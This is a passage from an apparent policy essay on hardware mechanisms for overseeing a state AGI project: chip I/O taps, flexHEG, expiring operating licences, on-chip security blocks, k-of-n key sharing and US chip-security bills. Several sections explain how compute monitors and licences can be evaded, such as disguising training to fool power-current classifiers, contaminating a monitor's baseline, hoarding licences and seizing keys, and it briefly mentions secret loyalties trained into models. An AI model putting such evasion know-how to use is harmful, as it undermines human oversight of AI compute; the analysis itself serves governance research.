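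Another approach to outside data is to monitor the whole data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose taps on every wire carrying data in or out. The taps would compute hashes of all the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and have a separate facility check it. The design needs no processor that both the operator and the auditor have to trust. They have not built it, but expect a demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus fairly cheap parts. Auditors would still need to enter the building to confirm that every wire had a tap.

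### Four routes to deployment

*Technical Options* considers four ways to add these functions to AI chips. The more secure ones generally take longer.

| Route | Speed | Security | Can it block forbidden work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips | Highest, because key signals stay inside the chip | Yes |
| Retrofitted hardware | Perhaps 2 to 4 years | Depends on the enclosure, since the added part is easier to separate from the chip | Yes, if it sits on the data path |
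| Firmware (built-in code that controls the device) | Perhaps 2 to 4 years | Limited to the protections the chip already has, which physical attacks can defeat | Yes, for example by requiring periodic authorisation |
| Software | Fastest, with early versions possible in the near term | Weak against an owner with physical access | No, because the owner can run different software |

For integrated hardware, Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that adding the mechanism to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. They use data from Epoch AI to estimate that a generation of chips remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one goes on sale. If a manufacturer had started work in December 2026, chips with the mechanism would displace the others between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. A slowdown in chip production would delay this, because older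 chips would make up a larger share of the total for longer.

These dates are too late for a project that starts soon. The flexHEG designers wanted the mechanism ready for large-scale use by 2027 because they expected the data centres built between 2025 and 2030 to stay in use for years. The shorter estimate of two to four years for retrofits and firmware assumes that a $10 million to $100 million third-party research effort succeeds and that its results are easy to integrate. If integration is hard, deployment has to wait for the chip designers to include the mechanism themselves.

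The routes also depend on different people. Firmware normally needs the manufacturer's signature, so neither the executive nor the board could change it alone. Retrofitted parts could come from a company the board chose, but the project's own staff would probably install them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests making tamper protection and attestation a condition of buying chips for high-security government uses. A legislature could write this condition into the project's first budget, because it would have much less leverage over the executive once the chips are installed and working.

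### How ready the mechanisms are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review of the wider field, lists seven mechanisms for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, and grades all 20 by technical readiness. Some have more than one grade because a simple version is much closer to use than a secure one.

| Grade | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or functional prototypes exist | Cloud providers' usage records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
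| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Identity checks on cloud customers, software that estimates a chip's location, attestation using existing commercial chips |
| Requires R&D | Technically plausible but without a working prototype | On-chip FLOP counting, flexHEG claims, proof of how a model was trained, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Approval of training runs with several parties' keys, networking limits built into chips |

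The paper finds that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty, such as on-chip FLOP counting and proof of training, are the least mature. Most of the mechanisms that regulators could use today provide monitoring or administrative control.

The mismatch is worse for a state AGI project. Export controls are useless because the executive administers them. Usage records and access controls work when an independent cloud company runs the data centre, but a state project may own its data centres. That leaves power monitoring and physical inspection among the main tools that are ready now, and both require the executive to give outsiders access. The approval scheme that would most directly give a board control over training runs is in the lowest grade.

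### What exists in 2026

The closest product on the market to a flexHEG is confidential computing, which isolates a program and attests to what is running. Until recently it had little use in frontier training because it did not work across multiple GPUs. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still treated this as its central limitation. Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has largely removed that limitation within a single rack. It combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and Nvidia says it is in full production. VentureBeat reported that it encrypts every connection among these processors and is the first platform to provide confidential computing across a full rack. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, it runs at close to normal speed and customers do not have to change their code.

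A run on 10,000 chips would still span about 140 of these racks. A state that pooled the country's computing power would also have a mix of chips, and Google's TPUs did not yet support the technology when elsiejang1 compared the options in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*.

In a state AGI project, the executive may be both the customer and the operator of the data centre, so the encryption in confidential computing mainly protects its work from outsiders, including its overseers. The attestation is more useful to an oversight board, which could use it to confirm that certain chips were running an approved program. The board would learn nothing about chips it didn't know about. The project could also switch confidential computing off, though the board would notice that the attestations had stopped.

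For now, a board that wanted evidence about a frontier training run would also have to trust Nvidia. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that this form of protection is fast but depends on the hardware vendor and on the quality of its implementation. In principle, overseers could avoid this dependence with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about a computation without revealing the data. But *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, calls these methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

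Some of the most encouraging experiments monitor chips without examining their internal workings. An early flexHEG prototype measured power consumption, and two studies in 2026 trained classifiers to recognise AI training from a chip's electrical current or its own usage data. The classifiers were 97% and 98% accurate in ordinary conditions. But when operators disguised the training in ways the classifiers had not seen before, detection fell as low as 43% in one study and 48% in the other, where a second test restored it to at least 98%.

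Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a monitor to recognize permitted work and flag everything else, rather than to recognize forbidden training. A probe clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current. The operator had declared that the chip would only answer users' requests or sit idle. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among this work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

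This is a strong result for a device that someone can attach from outside without redesigning the chip. But it comes from a single GPU running a small model, and the experiment assumed that the operator could not touch the probe and did not adapt to the monitor. The method also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. When Kimpson contaminated that recording with training, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work, so the verifier would have had no sign of the problem. In a state AGI project, the inspectors would have to make this recording on the executive's own machines. The probe also only detects training, so somebody else would have to stop it.

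### What a chip cannot see

Dalrymple originally imagined chips that would apply an agreed set of rules on their own, without reporting to anyone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which Dalrymple co-wrote, concludes that this is probably infeasible, at least in early versions. Many safety properties of frontier models are too vague for a device to test automatically, especially when someone is trying to fool it. A chip also cannot detect what people do with its output or who really benefits from the work. In the paper's example, a model searches a computer system for vulnerabilities, and the computation is the same whether its users want to repair them or exploit them.

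Suppose an oversight board approves a model for defending government networks, and a team loyal to the president uses it to break into the opposition party's computers. The chips would not block this, because they would be running an approved model on approved hardware, within every limit on computation. Nor would they block a few officials from keeping the most capable model to themselves. If someone trains a secret loyalty into a model, the chips could prove which data went into the training, but a person or another program would still have to recognise the data that caused the loyalty.

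Developers can also get around limits on model size by building a large system out of several smaller models, because a chip running one of them has no straightforward way to detect that it is part of something larger. The designers expect such systems to perform worse than a single large model, and suggest setting the limits lower to allow for them. They also propose having developers report what each model is for, which would make suspiciously similar training runs easier to spot, but in a state project the executive would write those reports.

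Chips have more control over the conditions in which a model runs. A flexHEG could encrypt a model's weights so that they work only on approved devices, and block the model from running without particular safeguards. A board could use this to require that every request pass through a monitoring program. The president's team then couldn't use the model without the monitor unless they defeated the hardware. But the monitor would have to determine from the request alone whether the target server belonged to a foreign hacker or to the opposition. The staff best placed to supply that information would work for the executive.

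## Chips that stop without a fresh licence

Engineers can build a chip to stop unless someone outside the project keeps approving its use, though the chip itself cannot detect whether its work is harmful. The approval is an operating licence, a signed permission that expires. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), compares it to the product licence that unlocks commercial software. CNAS was mainly concerned with export controls, and under its proposal a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out. A security module would block any chip that lacked current firmware or, where the rules required one, a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough.

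The research organisation RAND proposed much the same scheme in the same month, January 2024, and called it offline licensing. O'Gara and colleagues summarise it as a licence for a certain amount of work, a meter that measures how much the chip has done, and a mechanism that slows or stops the chip at the limit. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. But breaking a lock on AI chips might give an executive sole control of the most capable models, which is a stronger motive than the fee a customer would save by breaking Intel's lock.

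CNAS also wanted to use licences to deal with users who refuse to take part in a check required by law. That would be valuable against an executive that withholds evidence. A board could renew each licence only if it received the project's records, so the chips would eventually stop if the executive kept those records secret.

### What a licence contains and how the chip checks it

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) sets out the simplest version in detail. Each licence is a small file that identifies one chip, carries a serial number, and grants a number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs the file with its private key. Petrie's example grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which is about a week of continuous running at 1.7 billion cycles per second, roughly the speed of an H100.

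The chip then follows a short routine:

1. When it starts up, or when it has used up its allowance, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a plausible number, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number and adds the cycles to its allowance. If not, it sends an error message and does no computing.
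4. As it works, it counts the allowance down. At zero it halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time, which is easy to write rules about. However, the licence can only switch a chip on or off. To stop one training run it objects to, an oversight board has to shut down everything else on the same chips, perhaps including the defence of government networks, so it will hesitate.

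Finer controls are possible in principle. O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities a chip could meter, such as energy, arithmetic operations or data exchanged with other chips, and note that throttling could limit one function without affecting the others. A licence might also cover only approved models or workloads, but this is still an idea for future research.

The regulator can license chips it has no connection to. An operator with an air-gapped data centre can collect the chips' identity numbers, email them to the regulator, and carry the signed licences back in. This fills a gap in Hastings-Woodhouse's design, which has no remote way to shut down an air-gapped data centre.

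Petrie leaves open who should sign the licences, but advises against the chipmakers, who might approve them to avoid bad publicity. For a state AGI project, the natural signer would be the oversight board, alone or with other parties. The chipmaker would still matter because it signs the firmware, which stores the regulator's public key. Anyone who obtained the chipmaker's signing key could produce firmware without the licence check.

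### Withholding a signature

Overseers who want to halt a forbidden run by order have to find out about it, agree on a response, issue the order and get someone inside the project to carry it out. The run continues until they have done all four. If the chips need a fresh licence to keep operating, the run stops unless the overseers issue one.

When chips need fresh licences to keep running, delay hurts the executive instead of its overseers. An executive that refuses to explain what it is training gets no new licence. If it challenges the refusal in court, its chips stop once their current licences run out, so it has a strong reason to want a quick ruling. A president can normally weaken a watchdog by leaving its seats empty, but here a board without enough members to vote could not renew the licences, and the chips would stop. A law that renewed licences automatically in such cases would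 remove this advantage.

The reversal also puts more pressure on the people who sign the licences. Renewal may become a habit after a year without problems, and a refusal would then look like an attack on a national project, even though legally the board had only declined to give permission.

Licensing can stop only chips that check for a licence. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide "pause button" for AI training that includes offline licensing. They argue that its technical controls, chip tracking and legal rules are all necessary for it to work.

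Petrie's version has the advantage of needing only new firmware, which could be installed on chips already sold. Public documents suggest that the H100 has the necessary security features. Petrie guessed that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, though *Technical Options* later allowed two to four years for firmware mechanisms to come into use. The owner also has to install the update, and Petrie suggests compelling owners by law or tying the update to their warranty or future chip purchases. Those threats would work on a company, but an executive that can requisition data centres has less reason to fear them.

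Export control can also tolerate more leakage than domestic oversight can. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that chips disable themselves when a licence expires or when they detect tampering or an unauthorised move. The aim is to leave smugglers with fewer working chips, not to achieve perfect security. Disabling 90% of smuggled chips would be a great success. But a state AGI project that freed 10% of its million chips from licensing would still have 100,000, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks.

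### How long a licence should last

If the board issues three-month licences and decides just after a renewal to refuse the next one, the chips can run for almost three more months. The average is about six weeks if the decision comes at a random moment. At the rate used earlier, 100,000 H100s could perform 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so the project might finish the run that the board meant to prevent.

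Shorter licences narrow this gap but require more renewals, and each renewal can fail. The table assumes, for illustration, that one renewal in 1,000 arrives too late and that the chips hold no spare licence.

| Licence length | Most computation 100,000 H100s could do after a refusal | Renewals per year | Chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 | 0.4% |
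| 30 days | 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 12 | 1.2% |
| 7 days | 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 52 | 5% |
| 1 day | 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 365 | 31% |

An accidental shutdown would probably be a small problem for training, because developers save their progress regularly. Meta's Llama 3 training run survived hundreds of interruptions this way. A shutdown would be far more serious for a model that hospitals or air defences were using.

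Petrie suggests storing several licences on each chip so that a late renewal does not interrupt its work. After a refusal, the chip can then keep running until it has used all its stored licences, so one holding twelve weekly licences can run for about as long as one with a single three-month licence. Owners might also hoard licences if they expect a refusal. To prevent this, regulators could require attestation that a chip has used its old licences before they issue new ones.

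A chip's memory may limit how many licences it can accept. To stop anyone from using a licence twice, the chip could burn a tiny fuse for each one, but existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. A supply of 100 fuses would last less than two years with weekly licences and more than eight years with monthly ones.

A licence length of about a week seems reasonable for a project with 100,000 H100s, because the project could then do less than 10²⁶ FLOP after the board refused a new licence. A project ten times larger could do 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a week, so the board would have to shorten the licences as the project grew. No practical length gives much protection against the misuse of a finished model, since a team with one day left on its licences could still use the model to break into computers.

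### Thousands of switches on one chip

A firmware lock has a few critical parts, and an attacker with the right equipment may need to defeat only one of them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the lock across the whole chip. Manufacturers would build in thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block would check for authorisation on its own and control a simple function that the chip needs, such as addition or routing data.

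Each block has an allowance of zero when it powers on. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authoriser. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and sends it back. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit, then raises its allowance. Every operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops working. An old licence can't be reused because it was signed for an earlier random number. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching an earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

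A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. The H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of it.

Petrie argues that the design is strong because an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits around them, then do the same on thousands of other chips. Elsewhere in computer security, one successful attack is usually enough. Tricks that make a circuit skip a check are unreliable even against one target, and the features of an advanced AI chip are too small for most common circuit-editing tools to resolve. Each block holds only a public key, so it contains no secret to steal.

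This reasoning is persuasive for attacks on individual blocks, but weaker if all the blocks share a flaw, because an attacker who found it could defeat them together. Petrie therefore recommends putting several block designs on each chip, with different cryptographic methods. One of the designs uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block, and each licence must contain the 50 bits that the block specifies. Petrie estimates that an attacker who had seen five years of monthly licences would know half of the secret and still need about a year of guessing to forge a licence.

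This design has no working prototype yet. Chip designers would have to fit the blocks into already crowded layouts, and outsiders would have to inspect the design, manufacturing and key handling before they could trust the result. Replacing the old chips would then take years.

The main attacker Petrie considers is also weaker than a hostile executive. It is a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Petrie treats a state that openly attacks chips in its possession only as a more ambitious case and does not estimate how long the blocks would withstand such an attack. An oversight board would need that estimate more than any other, because it determines how much time courts and legislators would have.

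Sending the random numbers to the authoriser takes about 10 kilobytes per chip at every renewal, or roughly a gigabyte for 100,000 chips. Security staff at an air-gapped data centre may object to so much unreadable data leaving the building. Dalrymple's one-way link could not carry it, because the link lets approvals in and nothing out. Petrie's earlier firmware design fits such a link better, since the board needs the list of chips only once. But the chips could not then send the attestations that guard against hoarding.

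### What American law and chipmakers require

Congress is close to passing rules about the security of AI chips, though none of them would create an operating licence. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years, so they will probably become law. Negotiators had not released the final text as of 4 December.

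The Chip Security Act comes closest to the mechanisms discussed here. To catch smuggling, it would require the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking exported AI chips or monitoring stocks of them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version gives the department up to a year to impose a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion, but lets it choose which kind. Periodic inspections would be enough, with no change to the chip. Rehman objects that the bill does not require the inspections to be random, so a smuggler who knew the date could move the evidence beforehand.

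CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a provision for a later stage, in which the Commerce and Defense Departments would lead work on additional mechanisms, including tamper protection and throttling of a chip's functions. If the government judged these appropriate, it could make them mandatory within two years. Throttling is one of the three parts of RAND's licensing scheme, so the provision, if it survives in the final text, might eventually lead to something like an operating licence.

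The other two bills deal with trade. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block export licences for other advanced chips. This 30-day review is a legislative check on the executive, but it works in the opposite way from an operating licence, because the sale can go ahead if Congress does nothing.

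None of the bills would restrain a US government AGI project. They concern exports, foreign users and factory equipment, whereas the project would presumably use chips inside the United States. The executive would also administer the rules.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's location-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately accepted that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

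On 30 November, Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement. Specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States will have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia gave no start date. The software estimates where chips are from server data and communication delays, and it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology says such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

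In the method O'Gara and colleagues describe, servers at known locations send a chip a challenge and time its signed reply. A quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves little because the network may be congested or the owner may have delayed the reply, so a regulator can assume the worst. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an error of a third of a millisecond in the round trip shifts the estimate by about 33 kilometres (20 miles).

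Location checks could help overseers find chips that an executive had diverted to an undeclared site. They could not show what a known data centre was computing, and they could not work in an air-gapped one because its chips could not respond to them.

### The dispute over kill switches

Critics call chips that stop without permission "kill switches". The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) opposed RAND's proposal soon after it appeared. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, said publicly that the company's chips do not have kill switches or back doors and should not have them. Reber argued that such features would help hackers and hostile states and damage trust in American technology. Nvidia's new tracking rule doesn't contradict this, since software that locates a chip need not be able to stop it.

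If a country's armed forces came to depend on models from a state AGI project, an enemy that could switch off the project's chips could disable part of that country's military.

CNAS replies that operating licences need neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. Petrie's design contains no "off" command for an enemy to steal, because the chip stops only when its allowance runs out. Someone who stole the signing key could make new licences, but these would keep chips running. An enemy could still destroy the keys or block the delivery of licences, so Petrie proposes backup keys in several places, licences that last for days to give engineers time to restore the connection, and emergency delivery by satellite or by hand. Petrie also concedes that a faulty security block could stop legitimate work, and would rely on the testing chipmakers already do on other components.

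This design is a good answer to the fear that a hacker could stop every chip with one command, but it still depends on the people who sign the licences. If an enemy kept them from signing for longer than the licences lasted, the whole project would stop. The signers could also abuse their own power to stop it. Backup keys reduce the danger from an enemy, but each one is another key that the executive might seize.

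Longer licences would give the country more time to recover from an attack, but they would also let the executive ignore the board's refusal to renew for longer. An executive could therefore sincerely cite national defence when asking for six-month licences or for an emergency key held by the military. The emergency key would be the more dangerous concession, because the executive could use it to keep the chips running after the board had refused.

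## Approval that needs several parties' keys

Anyone who controls the only key that signs operating licences can keep a state AGI project running. Several proposals therefore require valid signatures or key shares from at least *k* of *n* named parties to approve an act. This rule, called k-of-n approval, protects against one corrupt or frightened key-holder and lets the project continue when one is ill or has lost a key.

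If six of nine parties must agree, three refusals still leave six possible signers, so it takes four to block an act. In general, the number needed to block is

*n* − *k* + 1

(Aarne and Petrie give it as *n* − *k*, which is one too few.)

Raising *k* makes it harder to push an act through but also makes accidental deadlock more likely. Suppose that each of nine signers independently misses 5% of licence renewals. A rule requiring six signatures would fail about once in 1,600 renewals, while one requiring all nine would fail 37% of the time.

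### Four arrangements that look alike

Researchers use the language of shared keys for at least four arrangements, and a scheme can include one without the others.

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| *k* signatures permit an act, such as one training run | Starting the run without enough approvals | What people do with the model afterwards |
| *k* signatures change the rules on the chips | One party rewriting the rules alone | *k* parties can rewrite them, perhaps including the rule about who approves later changes |
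| *k* shares rebuild a decryption key | Reading a stored model without enough shares | Nobody can take the model back once someone has decrypted it |
| Any one party can trigger a stop | Continuing over a single party's objection | One party can obstruct all the others, and copies of the model elsewhere keep running |

A signature requirement works only on chips that check for signatures. Splitting a decryption key among several parties protects a model on any machine, because the encrypted file is useless until enough of them supply their shares. But anyone who has decrypted the model can copy and keep it, whereas a signature can approve a single run and expire after a week.

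A single party can end the work if any party can trigger a stop switch, or if the licence to continue needs every party's signature. The two differ when an executive cuts off a key-holder's communications. Doing so may disable the switch, but it gains the executive nothing under the licence, which expires without the missing signature.

Aarne and Petrie also describe the reverse arrangement, in which a licence from any one of several major states would keep a chip running. A country's chips would then shut down only if all of those states refused to sign. This is a sensible protection against bullying between states, but it would be useless for overseeing a state AGI project if the executive held one of the keys, because the executive could sign its own licences.

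### Splitting a decryption key

The standard way to split a key is Shamir's Secret Sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while any number of lines can pass through one point.

Suppose three officials want to share a secret number, 42, so that any two of them can recover it. Someone picks a random slope, say 15, and draws the line

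*y* = 42 + 15*x*

Each official receives one point on it: (1, 57), (2, 72) or (3, 87). Any two officials can draw the line through their points and read off its height at *x* = 0, which is 42. One official alone learns nothing, because for every possible secret there is a line through that official's point. (Real systems replace ordinary arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes every secret equally likely.)

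A higher threshold needs a more complicated curve. For six of nine parties, it is

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

where *s* is the secret and the other coefficients are random. Six points determine the curve. Five points are consistent with every possible value of *s*, so five parties who pool their shares know no more about the secret than an outsider does.

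An AGI project could encrypt the model's weights with an ordinary key and split only the key this way, rather than the model itself. The key is only a few dozen bytes long. Whoever creates it might secretly keep a copy, although later methods let the parties generate a key jointly so that nobody ever has all of it. A harder problem is that chips ordinarily need the decrypted weights to run the model, so once the model is in use, its protection depends on the security of those chips.

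*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reviews ways to divide control of a model while it runs. Each party could hold a different part of the model's parameters, so that the model works only if all of them take part. The parties could use homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, and require everyone's private key to decrypt the results. They could also rely on confidential computing.

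With a divided model or homomorphic encryption, any party could withdraw its consent at any time. But homomorphic encryption is far too slow for frontier models, and the parties to a divided model would have to exchange data constantly. Confidential computing is fast enough, but it again relies on hardware that somebody can attack.

### How flexHEG chips accept new rules

The rules on AI chips will need changing as training methods improve and engineers discover flaws. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes replacing the manufacturer's signature on firmware updates with a k-of-n rule. Each guarantee processor stores a list of authorised signers and their public keys. When an update arrives, the processor follows these steps:

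1. It computes the hash of the new firmware.
2. It ignores signatures from anyone who is not on the list, and counts each signer only once.
3. It checks the remaining signatures against the hash and the signers' public keys.
4. It accepts the update if it finds *k* valid signatures, and otherwise refuses it.

Different changes could require different numbers of approvals. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within a fixed range. For example, an oversight board might let five of its nine members move a FLOP cap between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, but require seven for anything higher. The range matters as much as the number of approvals, because if it extended to 10³⁰, five members could in effect abolish the cap.

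An update could also change who approves later updates, or how many of them must agree. The board would need some form of this power because signers die, lose their keys and leave office. But it is also the most dangerous power in the scheme. If six of nine signers can change the list of signers, they can remove the other three and then lower the threshold to one signature. An executive who had six allies among the signers, even briefly, could control the chips from then on. Changes to the list should therefore need at least as many signatures as any other change.

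The flexHEG designers considered limiting future updates in advance. They could make part of the rules permanent, but then nobody could force chip owners to fix a security flaw in that part. Aarne and Petrie also doubt that anyone could write a precise technical ban on, say, updates that disadvantage one state. They think a ratchet that lets the rules become more permissive but never stricter would be easier to build. This would protect chip owners from abusive new restrictions, so in a state AGI project it would help the executive, not its overseers.

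A signed update also has no effect until somebody installs it, and an executive would have little reason to install a stricter rule quickly. *Technical Options* therefore combines updates with operating licences. Each licence would specify the oldest version of the rules that it allows, and a chip with an earlier version would stop working. A project with three-month licences could still ignore a new rule for up to three months.

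Aarne and Petrie describe treaty rulesets in which each version would expire after perhaps three months, and all the major states or blocs would have to sign its replacement. One state could then refuse to sign and let everyone's chips lock down until it got what it wanted. To prevent this, a smaller group, such as a majority, could extend the life of the current version.

That solution makes cheating possible. Once all the states have agreed to stricter rules, a few could secretly extend the old version for some of their own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures for an extension, having chips attest to the version they are running, and using signing devices that cannot approve two conflicting versions.

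If changes require unanimity, the initial rules matter most, because any party with a vote can block a change. An executive with a vote can block attempts to tighten a loose FLOP cap, and a single determined overseer can block attempts to loosen a strict one. The legislature would therefore have to get the initial rules right.

Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the power to lock chips down, but limiting it to those used for AI research. Chips that run finished models would fall back on basic rules that permit ordinary use, so a dispute about the next training run would not switch them off. Aarne and Petrie expect this fallback to be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware.

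### Permission for a single training run

Sastry and colleagues imagine several parties sharing control of a "start switch" for the riskiest training runs and uses of finished models. The parties would cast digital votes and vetoes, and the chips would start a workload only after every party had signed it. In a domestic version, the signers might include government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Sastry and colleagues think such a drastic measure may be justified only in extreme scenarios.

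A veto can spread power by making it harder for one actor to impose a risk on everyone else, but it can also concentrate power by giving each holder enormous influence over the technology. Systems with many vetoes have often blocked progress, even towards the goals the vetoes were meant to serve. In a state AGI project, the choice of signers matters more than their number. Most regulators belong to the executive branch, so a list of regulators could leave the executive with every key.

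Signers need to know what they are approving, but a digital signature covers only the hash of a workload, which doesn't reveal the purpose of the run. Sastry and colleagues warn that some details will be too sensitive to share, and suggest that zero-knowledge proofs might let a developer prove certain claims without revealing the rest. Classification makes this problem worse. If the executive decides what the signers may read, it can withhold the information they need and then accuse them of refusing without good reason.

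Checking several signatures is routine, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has settled how to manage the keys, how to choose the signers, how much delay the process would add, or what should happen when a signer does not respond. The rule for missing responses could decide a dispute. If silence counts as refusal and everyone must sign, one absent signer can hold up the project. If silence counts as consent after 48 hours, the executive can get a signer's consent just by keeping them from answering for two days.

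### Access to models without guardrails

Approval for training does not control what people do with a finished model, so Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups suggests requiring several people to approve any access to a model without guardrails. Davidson and colleagues see senior executives inside an AI project as the most serious threat, because they might already have such access or be able to demand it. Instead of requiring joint approval, a project could allow access only through an interface that logs and monitors every use.

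Neither measure helps if an insider can copy the weights or make another unrestricted model. Fine-tuning can remove a model's guardrails, and technical staff often fine-tune models for legitimate research. Davidson and colleagues say that preventing this needs more study. They also suggest not training models without guardrails, or making them only for specific tests and perhaps deleting them afterwards. This seems safer than relying on permissions, since an executive cannot gain access to a deleted model.

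One proposal for military AI is that orders should either pass through several officials or need approval from several high-ranking ones, with possible judicial vetoes. Several generals can restrain one rogue general, but the judges would make the most difference against a president, who commands all the generals.

### A plan with nine founders

The philosopher William MacAskill combines some of these arrangements in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. He models it on Intelsat, the international satellite communications organisation. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

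The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

The plan would reinforce these voting rules with technical controls. The project would encrypt the model's weights and distribute parts to all the founding members, and decryption would require two thirds of them to agree. The leaders of every founding member would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. MacAskill says both measures are meant to guard against the United States defecting, for example by taking full control of the data centres after the project had created AGI.

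With nine founders, six would have to agree to decrypt the weights, and any four could block it. The United States would therefore need five partners. Each founder counts equally, so any six of the others could decrypt the model without the United States. The voting rules would forbid them to deploy it, because all the members other than the United States could never have more than 48% of the votes together, but the encryption would not enforce those rules.

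Suppose the United States seized the American data centres just after the project finished training a model. If the only copy was encrypted, American officials would have only one share of the key and could not use the model. But the chips that trained it, and any already running it for users, would have worked with usable weights. The Americans might extract the weights from those chips unless the hardware kept them encrypted in memory and erased its keys under attack. MacAskill proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible", and protecting a model in use is probably the least certain part.

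Kill switches are meant to stop the machines. MacAskill does not specify whether one founding country could use a switch alone or would need others to agree. If one founder is enough, New Zealand could halt the entire project over a minor dispute. If several must agree, the United States has more time to disconnect the switches, which it could reach easily because the data centres are on its soil.

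In the notes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the plan, MacAskill mentions Shamir's method as one way to divide control of the weights. He also concedes that the United States might not accept the kill switches. Lukas Finnveden suggests a milder alternative, in which each founder would get a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own. But if the United States owned the half on its territory, it would keep those chips even if the other founders destroyed theirs. That could be plenty to run a finished model, which takes much less computing power than training one.

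The plan would nevertheless give its key-holders an independence that a domestic board lacks, because an American president cannot dismiss the government of Japan.

### Why the locks on nuclear weapons are a poor precedent

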